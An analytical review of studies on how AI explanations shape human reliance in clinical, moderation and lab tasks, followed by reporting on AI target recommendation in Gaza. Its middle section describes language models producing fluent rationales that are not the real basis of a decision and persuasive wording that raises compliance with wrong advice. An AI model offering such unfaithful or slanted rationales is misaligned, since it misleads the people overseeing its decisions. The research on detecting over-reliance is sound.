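In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. They analysed data from 283 people who answered alone before seeing the software's advice, which was right in 73% of cases. Some people saw only the software's prediction, while others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards it, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The researchers had assumed that participants would read these explanations.

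People took 1.9 times as long to reach a final answer with highlights as with a bare prediction, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. If a bare prediction takes four seconds to consider, these ratios give about 8, 13 and 16 seconds. An analyst with 20 seconds for the whole alert would spend most of that time on the text, although it contains the same information as the highlights. Spillner and colleagues think the difference is mostly due to length. However, the text and bar charts came from a second round of the study with different software, which may also have affected the times.

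People took 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first answer. This sensibly saves effort, but it means people pay the least attention to the explanation when they and the software have made the same mistake. If the analyst also mistakes the pipe for a launch canister, studying the explanation seems unnecessary.

Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation to test whether people were paying attention. It told them to choose the wrong answer, and 87% did not. The case was the easiest in the set, and everyone given the test had first chosen the same answer as the AI. The researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well, so the figure probably exaggerates how much people skip in general. But a reviewer whose software is nearly always right spends most of a shift on cases where the two agree, as they did in this test.

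When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and the bar chart by about 4.9, while highlights had no reliable effect. Among people with no experience of AI, text led 77% to switch when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so it persuaded them almost as often when the advice was bad. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These subgroup figures are only descriptive.

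Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, which is about what the software would have scored by itself.

### Medical students and the break-even error rate

Online volunteers predicting dropouts might not care enough about their answers. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, recruited 257 medical students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital. They paid the students for accuracy and donated more to patients when the students were more accurate. Each student worked through 15 real cases, so the experiment collected 3,855 diagnoses. For each case, the student divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Some recommendations came with clinical reasons, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white blood cell count. The experiment measured accuracy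 as the share of points on the correct diagnosis.

Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. Let g be the gain, h the loss and e the share of recommendations that are wrong. The average effect of adding explanations is

(1 − e) × g − e × h

and this is zero when

e = g / (g + h) = 4.3 / (4.3 + 4.6) ≈ 0.48

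On these figures, explanations improve average accuracy unless the software is wrong almost half the time. GPT-4o was wrong in 26.6% of cases, which gives an average gain of about 1.9 points. Khanna and colleagues report 3.2 points because their draft contains other estimates of the same effects. The break-even error rate is 58% with a gain of 6.0 points and a loss of 4.4, and 56% with a gain of 6.3 and a loss of 4.9, so the exact rate is uncertain but somewhere around half.

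This is a strong case for explanations for a student who wants a good average, because the calculation gives equal weight to a point lost to wrong advice and a point gained from right advice. If a lost point matters k times as much, the break-even rate becomes g / (g + kh). With k = 10, it falls from 48% to about 8.5%, which is far below GPT-4o's error rate, so explanations would not be worthwhile. The formula assumes that g and h stay the same as the software improves, but automation bias tends to grow as software gets better, so h will probably rise.

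A person who is there to catch errors should care mostly about h, which can be larger than the averages show. When the advice was wrong, students who started with the right diagnosis initially gave it about 80 of their 100 points. They left 36 points on it after seeing the wrong recommendation without reasons, and only 21 after seeing it with reasons. The recommendation caused most of the drop, but the explanation took away another 14 points from the students best placed to catch the mistake. Explanations helped students who started out wrong and then received right advice by about the same amount, 14 points.

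Khanna and colleagues also asked how far the students should have moved. If a student's initial belief in the recommended diagnosis is p, and the software is right with probability μ and otherwise equally likely to name any of the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

pμ / ( pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4 )

A student who starts with a 10% belief in the recommended diagnosis should raise it to 55%, given the software's true accuracy of about 73%. The researchers ran the formula backwards to find the accuracy that would justify each student's actual change in belief. Without explanations, students behaved as if the software were 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88% and 79%. A student who treats the software as 88% accurate would go from 10% to 77%. The explanations raised students' implied trust by about the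 same amount whether the software was right or wrong, so students gave the advice more weight but were no better at judging it.

Showing uncertainty helped somewhat. Some students saw probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single answer. When the software was wrong, they kept 18% of their points on the correct diagnosis, compared with 10% for students who saw a single answer. Adding reasons lowered these figures to 12% and 7%, which narrowed the gap from 8 percentage points to 5.

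### Rationales from language models

GPT-4o's clinical reasons were fairly dry. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more forceful writing would change the result. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, and the question is relevant to the military because targeting software now includes language models. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned above a certain amount or whether a pupil would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale.

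The rationales did not detectably change accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral rationale, and probably also with a persuasive one, but the effect weakened when the writing became extreme. The increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, feedback that an analyst approving strikes seldom gets so quickly.

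The extremely persuasive rationales also slowed people down. The measured delay leaves out much of the reading, because the text appeared word by word and the clock started only once all of it was on the screen. About 30% of people outperformed the AI when given a bare prediction or a neutral rationale, compared with about 23% when given one of the two persuasive kinds, but that difference could be chance.

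The stakes here were still invented. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on real decisions, conducted with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 health proposals should advance to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and some also saw its written reasons.

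Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations and made better decisions than those without it. Adding written reasons increased compliance further but did not improve the decisions. There were also signs that the reasons led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that on subjective criteria people followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those without. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. We would expect this if people check reasons when they can and otherwise go by how convincing they sound. The 72 experts responded much as the other evaluators did, so their expertise did not protect them.

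Some evaluators did use the reasons to challenge the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on the recommendation overrode it more often, especially when the AI gave reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the AI.

A later version of the research seems less favorable to explanations. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary from August 2026, only the bare recommendations brought evaluators closer to a panel of four experts. The 2025 abstract reports better decisions with both kinds of AI help. A company blog is weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts, but neither reports that the written reasons improved on a bare recommendation.

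### Why a fluent reason need not be the real one

These rationales show how easily a system can give a reason that isn't the basis for its decision. In the hotel experiment, a simple classifier that weighted individual words chose the label. Haduong and Smith then gave ChatGPT the review and asked it to explain, in fewer than 50 words, why the review was genuine or why it was deceptive. ChatGPT had no access to the classifier and could produce a reason for either label, so its rationales were unfaithful by construction, meaning they were not based on how the classifier chose the label. A targeting product that combined an image classifier with a separate language model could have the same fault, and no one could detect it from the sentence about the launch canister.

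The problem remains when the same model makes the prediction and explains it. Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to give its prediction first and the explanation afterwards. A language model writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before it, so an explanation written after the prediction cannot have helped produce it. At best, the explanation accurately reports what did. Lane and colleagues therefore describe such rationales as plausible narratives rather than insight into how the model works. Having the model reason first doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either, since Barez and colleagues found that reasoning written before an answer can also leave out what decided it.

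When Marusich and colleagues changed the instruction from neutral to persuasive, the writing changed a great deal, but the prediction stayed the same in 56 of 58 income cases and 55 of 58 school cases. The force of the writing therefore came from the instruction, not the strength of the evidence, and a reader who takes confident prose as a sign of a strong case will be misled. The reasons may still be true, because a true reason can be stated plainly or forcefully.

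GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its rationales with those from newer models and did not expect a new experiment to turn out very differently. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistaken rationales may be harder to recognise. None of these experiments tested this.

### Evidence for and against instead of a verdict

The clinical explanations did raise average accuracy, and the hotel rationales helped people who were under no extra pressure. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues suggest how explanations can have both good and bad effects. They had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI, with or without feature attribution. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases of people abandoning a right answer for wrong advice. But it was also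 associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with more people making that mistake.

On this account, explanations help people scrutinise advice, but they also create trust, which makes people scrutinise it less. The researchers randomised only whether an explanation appeared, so the evidence for the separate pathways is weaker than the evidence from a direct comparison. Still, the shift in responsibility is worrying if the explanation is supposed to help a person answer for the decision.

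One remedy is to withhold explanations when they are likely to do harm. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing them only when the AI's confidence exceeds 85%. In their simulation, this raises the average gain from 3.2 points to 3.8. But users would still see explanations for mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

A more ambitious idea, which Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, is to show evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested it with 450 people who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants had to choose which provision of German criminal law a post broke, such as the ban on hate speech or on public incitement. One group had no AI help, one saw a suggested provision with a short rationale, and one saw arguments for and against several provisions.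 Everyone with AI help received sound help on one illegal post and faulty help on another.

| | Verdict with rationale | Evidence for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point improvement when the AI was wrong is the largest protective effect in any of these comparisons. It was largest when the AI favoured a closely related provision, which is the kind of mistake that a verdict makes most convincing. It was smaller when the AI pointed to something legally irrelevant, because people given a verdict caught more of those mistakes anyway. The balanced display still carried the AI's error, since it gave the wrong provision stronger arguments than its rivals, which sometimes had only placeholder text. That contrast may have made the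 slant easier to notice than it would be in a real product.

Sekwenz and colleagues could not tell whether the loss of 4.7 points when the AI was right was chance or a real difference. If we take both figures at face value, the same calculation as before gives a break-even error rate of 4.7 / (4.7 + 28), or about 14%. Showing both sides produces more correct answers overall than giving a verdict only if the software is wrong more often than that. If it's wrong just 1% of the time, showing both sides is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation is at least 17 times as bad as making a mistake despite a right one. Many people would accept that ratio for a strike on a truck driver.

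People who saw both sides chose better, but they did not then act less severely or justify their choice better. When the AI favoured an overly broad provision, 92% of them chose a severe measure such as removing the post, compared with 82% of those who saw a verdict, though this difference was not significant. People also had to write down their reasons, and independent raters found no reliable difference in quality between the groups, including the group without AI. The paper's abstract says that verdicts can make people's reasons worse, but the results don't support this.

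The extra 32 seconds is also a modest addition to a task of more than three minutes, but an analyst may have only 30 seconds for an entire alert. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest saving the balanced display for cases where the model's confidence is low or the person disagrees with the model. That would keep routine cases fast, but it would not help when the analyst and a confident classifier both mistake the pipe for a launch canister.

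## Clinicians under a clock

Little public research has tested trained military operators under a deadline. There is more such research on clinicians, because many of them have to work fast and some will take part in experiments.

### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

Before a laboratory looks for mutations in a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, the test can miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long, so pathologists usually estimate the percentage from a brief look at the slide, and their estimates often differ widely.

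Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave this task to 28 pathology professionals, just over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated 20 images alone, then estimated them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper on the same participants, the software blurred the image and the AI's output after 7.5 seconds, but people could still answer after the countdown ended.

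Researchers often measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice. If I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved half of the way, so the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. People can also overshoot the advice or move away from it, which gives values above 1 or below 0. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1:

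|F − I| / ( |F − A| + |F − I| )

| Final estimate (initial 20%, advice 40%) | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The two measures agree whenever the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice. But the normalised version ignores direction, so a pathologist who moves away from the advice, to 10%, still appears to rely on it somewhat.

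Average reliance on this measure was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference is statistically significant but small. For the pathologist who started at 20%, it would move the final estimate from 29.6% to 30.8%.

Even this may overstate the effect of the countdown. Nobody did the second round without the AI, and people often give different answers when they look at the same slide twice. Someone who ignored the AI's 40% but happened to say 25% the second time would score 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which could raise the score without anyone relying more on the AI. In a regression by Rosbach and colleagues, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48. The regression has the same weakness, because a noisier first estimate predicts the second one less well, which can shift weight onto the AI's estimate.

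They also counted how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement. A judgement was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. Wrong advice overturned a right judgement in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, about 7%. Of these 38 cases, 19 came with the countdown, so hurrying did not make them more frequent. Their average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

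The 7% figure understates how common over-reliance was, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the 560, then people gave up a right answer in 38 of 140 cases, or 27%.

The AI reduced people's average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when people switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. A hospital that checked only the average error would miss this, even though the threshold determines whether the sample is good enough to sequence.

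The screen included two explanations, prototypes (typical examples meant to convey the model's reasoning) and marks on the cells that the AI had detected. Everyone who saw the AI's estimate saw both, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they helped. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the prototypes increased trust. The marked cells seem more useful, since a pathologist could notice that the AI had mistaken healthy cells for tumour, but pathologists had only 7.5 seconds to do so before the blur.

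Reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because the more experienced participants may have discounted good advice too. The pathologists as a group gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than they had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference is probably discernment, but a careful second look at the slide would also bring people closer to the truth without the AI's help.

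The experts' confidence did not reflect the added time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, their average confidence with the AI was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. They also seemed to give the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own mistaken one. The evidence for this is weak because the analysis included only cases in which the final answer was also wrong.

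### Recommendations for injured children

Unlike the pathologists, who had the whole image from the start, emergency department doctors get the facts one by one and start deciding before they have them all. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied how AI might help in treating badly injured children. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers from six US health systems. Each participant listened to 12 case reports based on real patients and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had another 30 seconds after it ended.

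They worked with three kinds of screen:

- No AI support.
- Organised information: the screen filled up with vital signs and examination findings as the report mentioned them, and highlighted abnormal values.
- Organised information with recommendations: the same screen, plus a risk estimate and a recommendation on each treatment once the report had ended.

The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They had first asked 19 physicians what such a screen should show. Seventeen wanted the recommendation and 15 wanted the patient data behind it, but only three wanted to know how well the model performed, which a doctor would need to know to decide how far to trust it. In later interviews, one physician described the organised information as a chance to "peek under the hood of the model", so it also served as an explanation. But everyone in the experiment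 who saw a recommendation also saw this information, so we can't tell what it added.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Without AI, people were right about 56% of the time. With information and recommendations, they were right about two thirds of the time and took no longer. Only this improvement was statistically significant. Information alone may have helped a little or not at all.

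Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that recommendations can improve such decisions, but their timing data make this less certain. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Answers that people settled on during the report were right 64% of the time in cases with a recommendation and 55% of the time with information alone, even though the two screens were identical up to that point. Part of this gap arises because the early answers exclude mistakes that people corrected after seeing a recommendation. But people made only 15 such corrections after right recommendations, so these probably don't explain the whole gap. Accuracy also didn't differ detectably between cases with right and wrong recommendations, which would be surprising if people were following them.

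The same data give a more favourable picture of how clinicians handled bad advice. Participants saw 71 wrong recommendations, and their final answer matched the recommendation in 34 cases (48%). In 26 of those 34 cases, they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared, so over-reliance on the AI can explain at most eight of the matches.

Late advice therefore did little harm, but it had little chance to help. Software could make its recommendation earlier, before the team starts preparing a transfusion the child doesn't need. But it would then have less information and make more mistakes, and people would be less likely to have formed their own view.

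The researchers asked the clinicians for written comments but did not measure their sense of control on a scale. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found disagreement useful because it forced a pause to think, while a surgeon found it unsettling. One surgical resident was afraid to contradict the AI, assuming its makers had trained it to the best standard. Others worried that overriding the AI could cause distrust in the team or count against them in court.

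Few participants had similar worries about the organised information, which one called "pretty objective". But it can also mislead, because the screen left out anything the team had not yet collected and so did not remind doctors of what was still unknown.

### Explanations that nobody had time to read

In the trauma experiment, the clinician made every decision. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, compared several ways of dividing decisions between a person and a machine. Seven health professionals worked through a simulated pandemic, sending each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got sicker while they waited. After a round without help, the participants tried three arrangements:

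- Advice: the software recommended and the person decided.
- Divided work: the software handled routine patients and passed on those who raised a moral question, such as two people who both needed the last intensive care bed. The person could change the division.
- Supervision: the software made every decision, using rules based on the person's earlier answers to a questionnaire about values. The person watched but could not intervene.

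In all three, the software offered explanations that included how confident it was, which facts had influenced its recommendation and why it had not chosen another option. The participants rarely used them. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Another, who was supervising the software, said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Afterwards, all seven said that explanations were useful. Staff may therefore tell an organisation that they want explanations and still not read them.

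Participants also skipped the explanations because they trusted the advice. Several thought it represented what doctors in general would do, and many changed their minds when it differed from their own view. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. But the advice came from the choices of ten people who were not medical experts. The participants mostly reported that they had adequate control, although they were deferring to a source they had misunderstood. One line on where the advice came from would have taken a second to read and might have helped more than any of the reasons given for it.

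When the work was divided between them and the software, most participants struggled to keep an overview because each bed the software filled changed their own options. When they supervised the software, they felt neither in control nor responsible, even though it was following values they had stated beforehand. This is a problem for the idea that people can exercise control in advance, as in van Diggelen and colleagues' example of a guided torpedo that carries out a moral decision people made before launching it. The misplaced trust in the advice shows that feeling in control is different from having it, but someone who doesn't feel responsible is unlikely to watch closely.

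This was a small, early study. All participants tried the arrangements in the same order, one missed a round for technical reasons, and two felt that arrivals came too fast. The researchers collected participants' impressions but did not measure how many wrong recommendations they caught.

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) propose a way to fill that last gap. They adapt the divided arrangement to firefighting robots and suggest counting the moral decisions that the robot wrongly keeps for itself and the person fails to take back. They discussed with a focus group of five experts how to measure control, but did not run the test. They still list the time it takes to read explanations as a disadvantage.

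### Doctors who improve on bad advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied how 228 US critical care physicians chose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is the largest recent experiment with practising doctors. The experiment had no deadline, but the physicians still worked quickly, taking a median of 106 seconds per case.

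They first tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in the complex cases where doctors would most want help, such as patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. The experiment used only complex cases. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw up to three to avoid.

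| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats was significantly better than no advice, but the single recommendation worked better than the list of options to avoid. This is surprising because people in the experiment on illegal posts made better choices with evidence for and against several options than with a verdict. The tasks are too different for us to know why the results differ. Some physicians found several conflicting options confusing.

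Physicians who saw one recommendation often chose something close to it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. They did this less often than unaided physicians when the advice was good, but seemed to do it more often when it was poor. In the poor-advice cases, their adjusted plans were usually much better than plans further from the recommendation. They also chose the AI's exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad, so they still over-relied on it. But Sivaraman and colleagues found that much of what doctors do with advice is neither accepting nor rejecting it.

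An analyst could use a doubtful recommendation in a similar way if they were able to ask for another image or a delay, not just approve or reject.

### From hospitals to military operations

Doctors and military operators both have years of training, which seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. A trained analyst might therefore over-rely on AI less than the volunteers who prescribed medicine for aliens. But the paper also concludes from other clinical studies that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

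Lives are at stake in both settings, but they weren't in these experiments. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which looks at AI for ambulance crews, notes that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions, delay a decision or fall back on mental shortcuts. Real danger could therefore increase under-reliance on AI as well as over-reliance.

Interruptions are also common in both workplaces, but most of these participants worked alone at a computer, so the experiments probably make careful checking look easier than it is. If an analyst has 30 seconds for a check that takes 25, a ten-second question from a colleague leaves too little time to finish it.

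Doctors get much better feedback than analysts who approve military strikes. A doctor can often see from a scan, a laboratory result or the patient's recovery whether a decision was right, and can learn over the years where the software tends to fail. An analyst who approves a strike on a truck may never find out that the truck was carrying pipe. In that case, more years of service would make the analyst more confident but no better at spotting the software's mistakes.

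Unlike a tumour, an enemy can deliberately deceive the analyst by building decoys and disguising launchers. A good disguise may fool both the analyst and the software.

The resident who was afraid to contradict the AI shows that hospitals have hierarchies too, but soldiers are under orders. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer, and the robot was as influential as the human. When the adviser then urged them to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Some cadets said they did not trust a computer's morals.

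The cadets had no deadline. No group answered again without advice, so some of the cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The advisers were also teammates. A recommendation that a commanding officer has already endorsed would presumably be harder to refuse, but Tossell and colleagues did not test that.

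## Target lists in Gaza and the twenty-second review

The cadets in that experiment made hypothetical life-and-death decisions with no deadline. In the autumn of 2023, Israeli intelligence officers were approving targets in Gaza, and one later said that approving each person took about 20 seconds. The officers who spoke to journalists gave an unusually detailed account of how people approved an AI system's recommendations in a war. They are all anonymous, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of what they say.

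### Buildings and people

Their accounts appeared in two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language outlet. The first, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, came out in November 2023 and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that processes large amounts of data and recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two armed groups in Gaza. A former intelligence officer said a person looked over the targets before each attack but didn't need to spend much time on them.

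The article's best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, who told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza. During an operation in May 2021, he said, an AI-based "machine" produced 100 a day.

That is a 730-fold increase, but it compares a slow year with a few days of war. The number of targets the IDF attacked per day rose less. It struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in the 51-day war of 2014, or roughly 100 to 120 a day, and 15,000 in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets of military value. By 2023, according to a senior officer quoted in the Jerusalem Post, the army could produce targets faster than it attacked them.

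The second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), rests on journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. The Lavender system recommended people instead of buildings. It learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, looked for those characteristics in the rest of the population, and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

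The officers didn't say exactly which characteristics counted. The commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, published a book in 2021 about how to build such a machine. Its examples of relevant characteristics include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. These are weak signs of militancy in a war, when many people lose their phones or leave their homes.

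Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said the list held 37,000 names at its peak. One of them, a senior officer whom the article calls B., said the number depended on where the army set the threshold, and that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores.

### What the reviewers checked

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to target an individual had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, then establish where he lived and when he was home. Staff would discuss the decision and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to sources cited in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). That was feasible for a few dozen commanders. The sources said that after Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's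 military wing as a target, whatever their rank.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% had ties to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without asking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

The officers said the only remaining identity check for junior militants was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

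The 20 seconds are therefore one officer's estimate of his own practice. They cover only the identity check, and a review of the expected civilian harm still followed. The Guardian notes that the published accounts don't explain how Lavender reached its conclusions, so we don't know whether it could have shown B. a reason.

The officers also disagree about how long this went on. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army didn't approve the automatic use of the lists until about two weeks into the war, and that it increased the number of people it tracked some weeks later. At least one of these accounts must be wrong about the dates.

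### The IDF's reply and the later evidence

The IDF's fullest reply appears in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people it had cleared for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful, and its procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

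The Israeli military also said that Hamas operates from homes, hospitals and schools, which the six officers partly confirmed. It rejected the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It had earlier said that the Gospel improves the quality of intelligence as well as the pace, and a senior intelligence official said that the system's targets allowed precise strikes with minimal harm to civilians.

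The two sides may partly be describing different things, since a directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure skip. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also found the accounts partly compatible, and held that the main question is what analysts did after the software's initial analysis.

But the disagreement about the software itself is harder to explain away. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His team ranked the results and chose a threshold for attack. That sounds very much like predicting who is a militant. However, the lecture was about the 2021 operation, and the speaker insisted that people made the final decisions.

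In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In *‘NAZA’*, an article named after the film and the army's abbreviation for collateral damage, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be in the house. They also say they had published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so the film adds witnesses but does not independently confirm the Lavender story.

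Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, objects that the film presents a partial view of the targeting process as the whole, because intelligence and estimates of civilian harm fed into decisions that others made. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of those decisions. These objections are reasonable against claims about what commanders intended, but weaker against B.'s account of how long he himself spent on a name. The IDF's chief of staff called the film an attack on the state, although Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reported that army officials had not yet seen it.

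In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violated the laws of war. But a legal analysis can't establish how long reviewers spent on each name. That would probably require the army's own records.

### Counting the errors and the hours

If the list had 37,000 names and a 10% error rate, as reported, 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army didn't necessarily attack everyone on the list, and strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours who were never on it.

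Checking a target's sex can catch a mistake only when the person wrongly listed is a woman. Nobody has published how many women were wrongly listed, so the table uses three possible numbers.

| Share of errors who are women | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,700 | 10.0% |
| One in ten | 370 | 3,330 | 9.1% |
| Half | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |

The last row is probably too generous. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. If so, fewer than half of the people wrongly listed were women, and the check could catch only those errors. The Guardian describes all 37,000 people on the list as men. If that is correct, the check would have caught no errors at all.

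The 10% figure is doubtful. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from about 7% to 13%. The changing threshold is a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people score above the original threshold and 93% of them are militants. Lowering the threshold adds 7,000 people, only 70% of whom are militants. The accuracy of the whole list falls only to about 89%, but three in ten of the new names are wrong, and a reviewer who doesn't know which names are new can't check them more carefully.

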